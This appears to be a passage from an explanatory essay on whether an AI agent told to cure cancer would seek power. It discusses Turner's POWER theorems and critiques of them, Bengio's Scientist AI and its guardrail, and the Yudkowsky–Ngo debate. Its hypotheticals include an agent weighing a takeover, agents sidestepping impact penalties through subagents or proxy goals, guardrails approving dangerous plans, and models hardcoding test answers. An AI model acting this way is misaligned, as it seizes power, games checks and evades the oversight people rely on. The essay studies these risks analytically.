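| Step | What grows | What it is useful for | Does the narrower rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the literature | Knowledge | Mostly medicine | Mostly |
| Find a mechanism | Knowledge | This cancer and perhaps others | Yes |
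| Build an assay | Tools | This enzyme | Yes |
| Train staff | Skill | Many laboratory jobs | Yes, if the staff can refuse orders |
| Raise money | Resources | Almost anything | Only if the hospital holds it |
| Buy computing power | Resources | Almost anything | Only if someone else controls its use |
| Run a trial | Knowledge and influence | This drug, though influence helps with more | Yes, if doctors control access to patients |
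| Publish | Knowledge and reputation | Medicine, though reputation helps with more | Mostly |

Under the narrower rule, the agent would be something like a very good adviser to a programme that other people run. It could read, propose experiments, interpret the results and ask for money, all of which is recognisably work on curing cancer. But the agent would still become more able to cure cancer, so this rule differs from the one Turner stated. It is closer to AUP with auxiliary goals, which also ignores most narrow gains, except that AUP doesn't depend on who holds an ability.

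### Knowledge as progress and as ability

Suppose there are 100 candidate drugs, exactly one works, and the hospital can afford to test ten. The chance of finding the cure is 10 per cent. The agent then discovers the mechanism, which rules out 80 candidates. With the same ten tests, the chance is now 50 per cent.

The discovery is progress because it makes the cure five times as likely. It is also a gain in ability, because the same laboratory with the same budget can now do something it probably couldn't have done yesterday. Penalising the gain would also penalise the progress, since they are the same event. One could say that the courier got nearer to her customer's door without getting stronger, but a researcher who has found the mechanism is nearer to the cure only because she knows more.

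Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's depend on what it means to promote a goal. On one possible account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. The discovery then promotes the cure, and there is no further question of whether it was progress or ability.

A ban on every gain in ability would also have to cover other kinds of learning. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that an agent can always ignore free information and do what it would have done anyway. In an idealised model, information can therefore widen but never narrow the range of things an agent can bring about.

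### What the narrower rule costs

The restricted programme would probably be slower, because the agent has to ask for money and wait for doctors, and can't run a thousand copies of itself overnight. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within weeks, the system has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test millions of compounds at once.

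Nobody wants that plan, and the narrower rule excludes it because the agent would need control over every human body. But cancer kills someone every 3.5 seconds, or about nine million people a year, so people have a strong reason of their own to want a fast cure. The longer the rule delays a cure, the more tempted they will be to relax it.

Narrow steps may also not be enough. Cancer is many diseases, and the best way to cure most of them might be a general tool, such as an accurate simulation of human cells. The same simulation might help someone design a poison. People could own the simulation and let the agent use it for approved jobs, but an agent that can use a tool whenever it likes has most of the ability it would gain by owning it.

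Who holds an ability is also harder to judge than the table suggests. Staff who carry out instructions they don't understand are close to being obedient subagents in Armstrong's sense. If the hospital always pays for whatever the agent requests, it hardly controls the money. The better the agent is at the work, the less often anyone will have a good reason to refuse its requests.

### Average ability over many goals

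Even if the adviser's plan is a good one, an agent that simply wants a cure may prefer to hold the money and computers itself. Turner and several colleagues, Shah among them, tried to prove that most goals would give an agent a reason to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, began by defining the POWER of a state, which they wrote in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

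POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E averages over many possible reward functions R, with V* calculated separately for each. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control the reward for the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the figure from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the better of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. With three states, the average is 3/4. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, and any state that offers a real choice has more.

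POWER gives a formal meaning to "general". Curing this cancer might be one of 1,000 equally weighted goals. If discovering the mechanism raises the scaled V* for that goal from 0.1 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, POWER rises by 0.0004. If a large sum of money raises V* for every goal by 0.05, POWER rises by 0.05, 125 times as much. The comparison depends on the list of goals. If the list had only ten, the discovery would raise POWER by 0.04, almost as much as the money.

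Like V*, POWER assumes perfect planning. Turner and colleagues therefore give a second version, which uses the best policy the agent has found. In their example, an agent can finish in any of five states, but it can reach two of them only by picking a particular action from an astronomical number. With random rewards as before, an agent that knows nothing about this world and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it has learned how to reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 if it learns how the whole world works. The world doesn't change, so the whole increase comes from learning. A penalty based on this version would register an agent's learning, while one based on V* might not.

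### Why most goals favour keeping options open

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a later example, in which the video-game character Pac-Man can turn left and die, or turn right and finish with either an apple or a cherry. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four. Whenever death is best, swapping its value with the apple's produces a goal for which staying alive is best.

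The general proofs rest on the same kind of swap. Each policy available from a state s determines how often the agent will visit every state, with later visits discounted. F(s) is the set of all these visit counts, one for each policy. State s offers at least as many options as s′ if someone can swap the labels of some pairs of states so that everything in F(s′) also appears in F(s). The comparison may leave out options in F(s′) that no goal would make uniquely best. For every distribution of goals,

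number of rearrangements in which POWER(s) > POWER(s′) ≥ number in which POWER(s) < POWER(s′)

A rearrangement redistributes the same rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for actions. Suppose action a leaves the agent a copy of every option that action a′ leaves, and the agent can reach the states that follow these actions only by taking one of the two. Then a is optimal under at least as many rearrangements as a′.

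Large environments rarely contain such exact copies. Turner and colleagues' main theorem needs less symmetry because it covers agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run, so the route doesn't matter. It compares the final states and repeating loops where an agent can end up. If one set of these contains a copy of another, and neither shares any states with the remaining ones, then at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller. Shutdown is usually one final state among many, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

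Seeking POWER is sometimes not the best plan for most goals. In one small example, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet north-east is optimal for two thirds of random goals. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, so a few goals that gain a lot can raise it even when a different route is better for most goals.

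Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies in worlds that the agent can observe completely, and they noted that real tasks are rarely like this. They conjectured, but didn't prove, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also said they had no formal account of when an agent that seeks POWER takes it from others.

### Agents that don't optimise

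Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption that the agent is optimal. Let p(A) and p(B) be the chances that an agent chooses an outcome in set A and in set B. These chances depend on the agent's settings, which might be its utility function or some other input. Turner and Tadepalli call the agent's way of choosing *retargetable* from A to B if a single rearrangement turns every setting for which p(A) > p(B) into one for which p(B) > p(A). They prove that at least as many rearranged settings then favour B as favour A.

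For Pac-Man, A is death and B is the two fruits. With the values 10, 5 and 0 again, five ways of choosing give the following counts.

| How the agent chooses | Living is likelier | Dying is likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
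| Always dies | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Lowering an agent's standards doesn't remove the tendency to seek power, and neither does making it perverse or careless. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem still applies to a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 4. The only example it doesn't cover is the agent that always dies, because changing that agent's values doesn't change what it does. Turner and Tadepalli argue that useful general-purpose agents will be retargetable, since people want to direct them to many tasks.

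The agent that picks at random also shows how little "seeking" the theorem requires. It lives more often than it dies only because two of the three possible outcomes leave it alive. It wouldn't give up anything or take any risk to stay alive.

### From most goals to one goal

These theorems compare a goal with its rearrangements, but the designers of an agent to cure cancer are trying to give it one particular goal. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut itself down, no matter how many rearranged versions of it would not. We can use the theorems to predict what the agent will do only if we have some reason to think its designers could easily have produced one of those other versions instead.

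Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that didn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Counting rearrangements can't establish how well designers do at this. Most rearrangements of a cancer goal are also goals that nobody would choose, such as one in which some arrangement of the furniture is worth as much as a cure was in the original.

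The count also depends on how someone divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states isn't enough, and their similarity matters too. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, though not to its mathematics.

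Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from random goals but reaches a weaker conclusion. Gallow allows an agent to care about how it gets something as well as what it gets, so an agent that wants to calculate π may dislike interrupting the calculation to conquer anyone. With random desires of this kind, an agent making a single decision is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. Gallow still finds three biases, toward options that leave less to chance, options that preserve the agent's desires, and options that may lead to more choices later.

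None of these is quite a bias towards power or survival. Suppose an agent can either stop and live, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. More possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, because the agent can't predict what it will decide afterwards. The case for self-improvement is therefore much weaker for random goals than Omohundro and Bostrom suggested.

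### Long tasks and short ones

Gallow also considers an agent with a known goal, which is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for the agent to develop new technology or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

Cancer research takes much longer than fetching milk. Suppose a task takes T years, and an agent can spend one year gathering resources that double its speed. The task then takes 1 + T/2 years, which is faster whenever T is more than two. The extra year would make no sense for fetching milk, but it would shorten a 20-year cancer programme to 11 years. An open-ended goal strengthens the case for gathering resources first, because the agent can use them on other cancers after curing the first one.

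The agent doesn't have to gather the resources itself, however. If the hospital supplies them, the programme also takes 11 years, or 10 if nobody has to stop work. Growing ability is very useful for a long task, but much of the benefit doesn't depend on who has it. The agent has a reason to want its own control only if it expects the hospital to refuse, delay or interfere.

Thorstad and Gallow warn against assuming that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. Gallow could do more as a billionaire but doesn't think the money is worth the time it would take to earn. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent trying to cure cancer might likewise refuse to seize a hospital if it cared about patients. An agent that cared only about how soon the cure came would have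 no such reason to refuse, so this reply works only if designers manage to give the agent other values too.

### Which kind of power a cure needs

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that most goals favour power. He models power as the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything another position allows, and more, a maximiser with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. The agent is almost certain to choose it if it widens the range in every direction.

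Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose, for example, that there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any outcome it chooses to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

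| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney calls an agent that likes most outcomes "easy to please". Such an agent wants protection against the few bad outcomes. An agent that wants only a cure for cancer is hard to please, since most possible futures don't include one. It will want whatever makes the few unlikely futures with a cure more likely, such as laboratories and computing power, and may care less about guarding against disasters that leave its research unharmed.

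Tarsney thinks power will be a better guide to AI agents' behaviour if they have a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Near-absolute power would also tempt most maximisers, unless their prospects are already good or they would lose a lot by seeking power. Suppose a takeover has an 80 per cent chance of success and would then make a cure 99 per cent likely, while failure means shutdown and no cure. Attempting it gives about a 79 per cent chance of a cure, so the agent has reason to try if the hospital's programme offers a 50 per cent chance, but not if it offers 90. As with Forethought's promised payments, supporting the research well discourages a takeover only if the agent trusts that the support will continue.

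An agent can also gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Most scientific knowledge is like this, because the agent and the hospital can both use a published mechanism. Computing power usually isn't, since two people can't both run a processor at full capacity. Designers mainly worried about people losing control therefore have more reason to limit an agent's computing power than its reading.

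### Whether the agent keeps its goal

A long programme is useful only if the agent is still trying to cure cancer several years later. Omohundro and Bostrom expected rational agents to protect their goals from change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. An agent that gives up its goal makes the goal less likely to be achieved, but once it has done so, it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants, so it doesn't act irrationally at any point.

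This doesn't contradict Gallow, who finds that agents with random desires are more likely to preserve them in many decisions, because an agent may usually do something even if it isn't required to. One reader commenting on a forum post about the timing paper argued that people will probably build AI systems that judge future events by their present goals, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that aren't. This argument seems especially strong for cancer research, since a hospital has little use for an agent that may abandon its goal halfway through a trial. But the timing argument doesn't address money or computers, which an agent might want for as long as it has the goal.

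### What trained systems do

Gallow concludes that people will learn more about these dangers from careful empirical work than from armchair reasoning. Thorstad offers a small piece of evidence about Russell's example. He told GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and said its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

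The answer shows that a language model can recognise what people mean by "cure cancer", even when the instruction leaves most of it out. Russell's system had no such understanding, or didn't act on it. But Thorstad only asked the model what it would do, rather than having it run a laboratory. He also asked about an atrocity, whereas an agent might gain power through steps that each look reasonable, such as asking for a larger computing budget or keeping access to patient records after a trial ends. A better test would give an agent a real research task with more money, access and computing power than the task required, and record what the agent took and whether it gave anything back.

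## Whether capability can exist without the pursuit of a goal

Testing how much money and computing power an agent takes only makes sense if the cancer programme uses an agent, and Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, thinks it may not need one. Turner's instruction limits the ability of an agent that has a goal, whereas Bengio wants a system that becomes as able as possible but has no goal. His critics doubt that designers can build such a system, because solving a hard problem seems to consist largely of searching for whatever achieves an end.

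### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, which are the actions open to it. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. They propose a system called the Scientist AI, which is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, very few affordances and no goals.

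The system has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that would explain the data and gives each a probability. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories and weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a tumour has a 0.8 chance of shrinking under a theory with probability 0.7, and a 0.1 chance under a rival theory with probability 0.3, the inference machine returns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

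The training data separate "someone wrote that this drug works" from "this drug works". The first is an observation about a text, and the system has to estimate how likely it is that the second, a possible cause of that text, is true. Bengio and his co-authors hope this will lead the system to explain what people write instead of imitating it, since a system that imitates people may also pick up their aims. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

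Even a system like this could influence events. Suppose a hospital asks how likely a cancer trial is to recruit enough patients. If the system publishes a figure of 90 per cent, donors pay for more clinics and the chance becomes 90 per cent, but if it publishes 10 per cent, donors leave and the chance falls to 10 per cent. Both predictions would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, which removes the choice.

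### Choosing the next experiment

In a cancer programme, the Scientist AI would propose theories of why the tumours grow and suggest experiments to tell them apart. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data. A second program would choose experiments by their expected *information gain*, which is how much uncertainty about the theories the result should remove:

information gain = H(theories) − E[H(theories after the result)]

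H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely theories have an entropy of two bits. If each theory definitely predicts either a positive or a negative result, three possible experiments compare as follows.

| Experiment | Theories that predict a positive result | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a well-known test | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |
| Block one enzyme | 1 of 4 | 0.81 bits |
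| Block a pathway that two theories share | 2 of 4 | 1 bit |

The program would pick the more informative experiments more often, but not always the best one. It would learn from simulated results, so nobody would have to reward it for laboratory results.

By Bengio's own definition, this program comes close to pursuing a goal, since it prefers experiments that leave people better informed. Whether that preference leads it to seek power depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the laboratory can gain one bit a month, or spend six months expanding and then gain three bits a month. Expanding gains nothing in the first month, when an experiment would gain one bit, but after two years it yields 54 bits instead of 24. The program therefore has a reason to ask for a bigger laboratory if it scores a whole research programme, but not if it scores one experiment at a time.

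Information gain also doesn't measure harm. An experiment that gave everyone tumours, as in Russell's example, would be extremely informative. Bengio and colleagues therefore want another copy of the Scientist AI to act as a *guardrail* that estimates each proposed experiment's chance of doing harm and rejects the experiment if that chance is too high. Because a system might also tamper with its sources of information, they propose excluding such tampering from the experiments it may consider.

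The arrangement also depends on people staying in the loop. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a different kind of "AI Scientist" that works with an automated laboratory to design experiments, run them, process the results and start again. Bengio and his co-authors warn that someone could turn their system into an agent in much the same way, by repeatedly asking it what to do, acting on its answer and telling it what happened.

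### The safety argument and what exists so far

The 2025 proposal contained no equations, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the part of the system that makes predictions. The argument's main requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, meaning that training never favours a predictor because of what its answers cause. The predictor may forecast the effects of an answer, but those effects never become a reward. Unlike MONA, this method uses no rewards or approval and trains the predictor only to explain a fixed set of data.

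Bengio and his co-authors accept that training might still produce a dangerous predictor by chance, so they put a bound on how likely this is:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

When possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If in every group at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

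The proof takes only a few lines, but it is hard to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and someone wants to harm 100 users, which would take a mistake at each of 100 critical turns of conversation per user. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

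That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly classifies one kind of manipulation as harmless may misjudge thousands of conversations as a result, so R could be far larger than the example suggests. Red-teaming, in which people search for dangerous predictors, could show that R is large but couldn't prove that it is small.

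The 2026 argument also leaves out misuse, ordinary mistakes due to missing data, and the safety of any agent built around the predictor. It lists requirements for separating facts from reported claims, but doesn't give a finished procedure.

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, in 2025 to build the system. LawZero's *Research* includes a study of existing language models but no results from a trained Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it would use to train and evaluate "core components" of the system. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the organisation has since secured 300 million Canadian dollars for the next phase. So far, LawZero has a design and a theoretical argument, but nobody has shown that such a system can do useful cancer research.

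### Whether the plan itself is the danger

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo debated a closely related question. Yudkowsky is a co-founder of MIRI and thinks AI alignment extremely difficult. Ngo, another AI safety researcher, was less pessimistic. Shah summarised the exchange in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), and Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will want AI systems that can produce plans with very large effects on the world.
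2. Such plans run into obstacles, so a system can produce good ones only if it forecasts consequences, notices what might go wrong and searches for ways round it.
3. Developers select systems for how impressive their results are, so they will eventually get systems that do this kind of search in general.
4. That selection doesn't determine which ends the search serves, and most ends favour survival and power.

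Ngo questioned whether useful systems need to go that far. For instance, AI might help people do better alignment research without making long-term plans in the real world. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written after the debate, starts from the observation that AI systems had met several "grand challenges" with far less generality than people expected. A program that beats every human at chess, for example, is useless for nearly everything else.

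This is encouraging for some parts of cancer research. Working out how a protein folds turned out to be a prediction problem, and finding a mechanism may be one too. Managing a 20-year programme looks much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. He also thought that any system good enough at alignment research to make a difference would almost certainly be dangerous already.

Ngo also suggested that a system might state a plan for achieving a goal without carrying it out. Yudkowsky answered that the plan itself is dangerous. If a search produced a plan for a slightly different end from the one people meant, and they couldn't understand the plan well enough to notice, following it could kill them even if the system wanted nothing. A plan to give everyone tumours would do as much harm if a hospital followed it as if a machine did.

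The Scientist AI faces the same objection if someone uses it to choose plans. A simple program could send the inference machine a million plans for curing cancer and keep the one with the highest probability of success. The inference machine only answers questions and the program only compares numbers, but together they search for whatever achieves the goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that picking high-probability plans might resemble reward maximisation and carry similar dangers.

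Their guardrail would help, but the search can favour dangerous plans that the guardrail wrongly approves. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous and the guardrail misses 1 per cent of the dangerous plans, ten dangerous plans in a million will pass. Those ten are a tiny share of the plans that pass, but if they also have the highest predicted chance of a cure, the program will choose one of them every time. The 2026 safety argument is least reassuring here because it is strongest for harms that take many coordinated errors, and one wrong approval could be enough in this case.

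Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger against letting the system choose a whole programme than against the experiment-by-experiment cycle that Bengio proposes. If the hospital asks only whether a particular enzyme matters, people can test the answer in the laboratory before they rely on it. A long plan is harder to check, particularly if nobody understands why it works.

Ngo also suggested that people might constrain how a system reasons about consequences, or build one whose main aim is to produce plans with some other property, such as deference to its user. Yudkowsky agreed that such systems are possible but thought they would be hard to build, because the restrictions tend to weaken the reasoning that makes a system useful. He also thought the first very capable systems probably wouldn't be like that. This is a forecast about what developers will do, so it doesn't show that capability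 and goal pursuit must go together.

### Reward and the goals that training produces

If training on outcomes does give a system a goal, it may not be the goal the designers wrote down. Turner argued this in 2022, reversing how he had used reward functions in his earlier work. His main claim was that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent.

He was writing about *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a neural network so that whatever led to reward becomes more likely in similar situations. In his example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens those processes. The robot may come to care about clearing up rubbish and have no interest in the button. If it later learns that it could press the button itself, it has no obvious motive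 to do so.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that training also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object in an agent's world is in the place where it earns reward, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

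Turner's claim doesn't apply to a program that plans by calculating reward and picking the highest total, because reward is that program's target. Critics added that a network might learn to plan like this internally, even if its training method doesn't involve planning. By 2025 Turner had conceded that he had overlooked the fact that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may think about reward early on, and training may reinforce those thoughts. He also distinguished his claim from the common finding that models cheat, for example by writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. A model that does this gets reward in a way its designers didn't intend, but it needn't value reward for its own sake.

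The equations in his 2020 series describe a planner's goal if designers build the planner to compute R minus the penalty for every plan and pick the best one. If designers instead use R minus the penalty to train a network, the equations only set how strongly each action is reinforced, and the network could have a different goal, G.

In the hospital, every patient who recovers during training also goes home. A network rewarded for recoveries might therefore learn to aim at emptying beds. Once in charge of a real hospital, it hires a fleet of buses to take patients home early. The buses don't help patients recover, so V* for R hardly changes and the own-goal penalty stays close to zero, although the agent has become much more able to pursue G. Turner's bound doesn't help, because it limits the agent's ability to pursue R minus the penalty, and the agent isn't pursuing that either. Auxiliary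 goals work somewhat better, since a fleet of buses would be useful for many of them.

The same argument weakens some of the objections to these penalties. Armstrong's agent builds a subagent because it searches for any plan that avoids the penalty. A trained network may never look for such a plan unless something similar was rewarded during training. The SafeLife experiments measured how much damage trained agents did, so their results don't depend on what the agents were pursuing.

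If Turner is right, a trained system's goal is harder to predict from the reward function, but his argument gives no reason to think that the system will have no goal. The difficulty of predicting the goal is partly why Bengio wants to remove rewards for outcomes from training.

### Stored, acquired and used

People who say that capability can exist without the pursuit of a goal may mean that a system can have a capability it doesn't use, that it can acquire one without pursuing a goal, or that it can use one on an open-ended problem without pursuing a goal. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

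*A capability can be stored without being used.* This is clearly true of books, and there is some evidence that it is true of AI systems too. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, with Shah among them, defined goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal. They measured it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its capabilities allow − random result)

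A score of 1 means that the model fully uses its capabilities, so even a weak model can score 1. A score of 0 means that the model performs no better than chance.

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block is slightly wrong, so measuring it repeatedly gives a better estimate. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that accurately throughout the tower task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the model's real towers 16.4. The real towers are 1.4 centimetres taller than random ones and the simulated towers are 2 centimetres taller, so the model's score is 1.4/2, or 0.7.

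Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and most didn't use their full capabilities on every task. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger job. Encouraging them to try harder helped only a little. However, these models are now old, and the study left out the "thinking" models of the time, which often made up the environment's responses. Combining several skills may also be a skill in itself, in which case some of the shortfall was a lack of ability.

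The score also doesn't show whether a model has goals of its own, because the researchers supplied the goal. An unused capability isn't necessarily safe. If a better prompt or a little more training would lead the model to measure more carefully, either might also lead it to use a more dangerous skill.

A system can become capable without pursuing a goal. Language models learn a great deal by predicting text, and Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained only in this way isn't goal-directed, though a user can make it behave like an agent by describing a goal in the prompt. Systems that predict protein structures are a similar example. So a system can probably acquire a good deal of scientific ability without anyone rewarding it for changing the world.

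A model trained on text may learn people's goals as well as their knowledge, which is Bengio's reason for starting again with specially sorted data. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that methods meant to be safe by design usually differ greatly from how developers train the leading models. Nobody can tell how much ability a Scientist AI would lose until someone trains a large one.

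Even then, it would be hard to tell from the system's behaviour that it had no goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a measure has to distinguish a system that training has directed towards a goal from one that is only able to reach it. Its example is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a definition based on best possible behaviour doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that is wandering. The score used by Everitt and colleagues has the same gap, because its denominator is zero, and the score undefined, when a model's capabilities can't improve on chance.

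Researchers have therefore started to look inside models as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may pursue a goal and still fail because it lacks ability. The paper combines tests of behaviour with *probes*, small programs used to look for information about the goal in a network's internal activity. The agent performed well when the researchers altered its tasks without making them harder, and when a task required an intermediate goal, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. A probe might also find a goal in a system that is only predicting how somebody else will pursue one, and an honest Scientist AI would have to make such predictions all the time.

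The claim that matters most for curing cancer is that a capability can be used on an open-ended problem without pursuing a goal. It is also the claim with the least evidence. The Scientist AI would be the obvious test, but there is no trained version.

The claim is also ambiguous, because the predictor may pursue nothing while the hospital as a whole pursues a cure, if people choose the questions, run the experiments and decide what to do with the answers. Bengio accepts this, and puts whatever agency the work needs in people or in separate code that people can inspect. The hospital would still become more able to cure cancer with every theory it confirmed, which Turner's instruction forbids an agent to do. If the staff gradually stopped checking the predictor's suggestions because the suggestions were nearly always right, the hospital would be running the automatic loop that Bengio warned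 about, even though nobody had changed the predictor.
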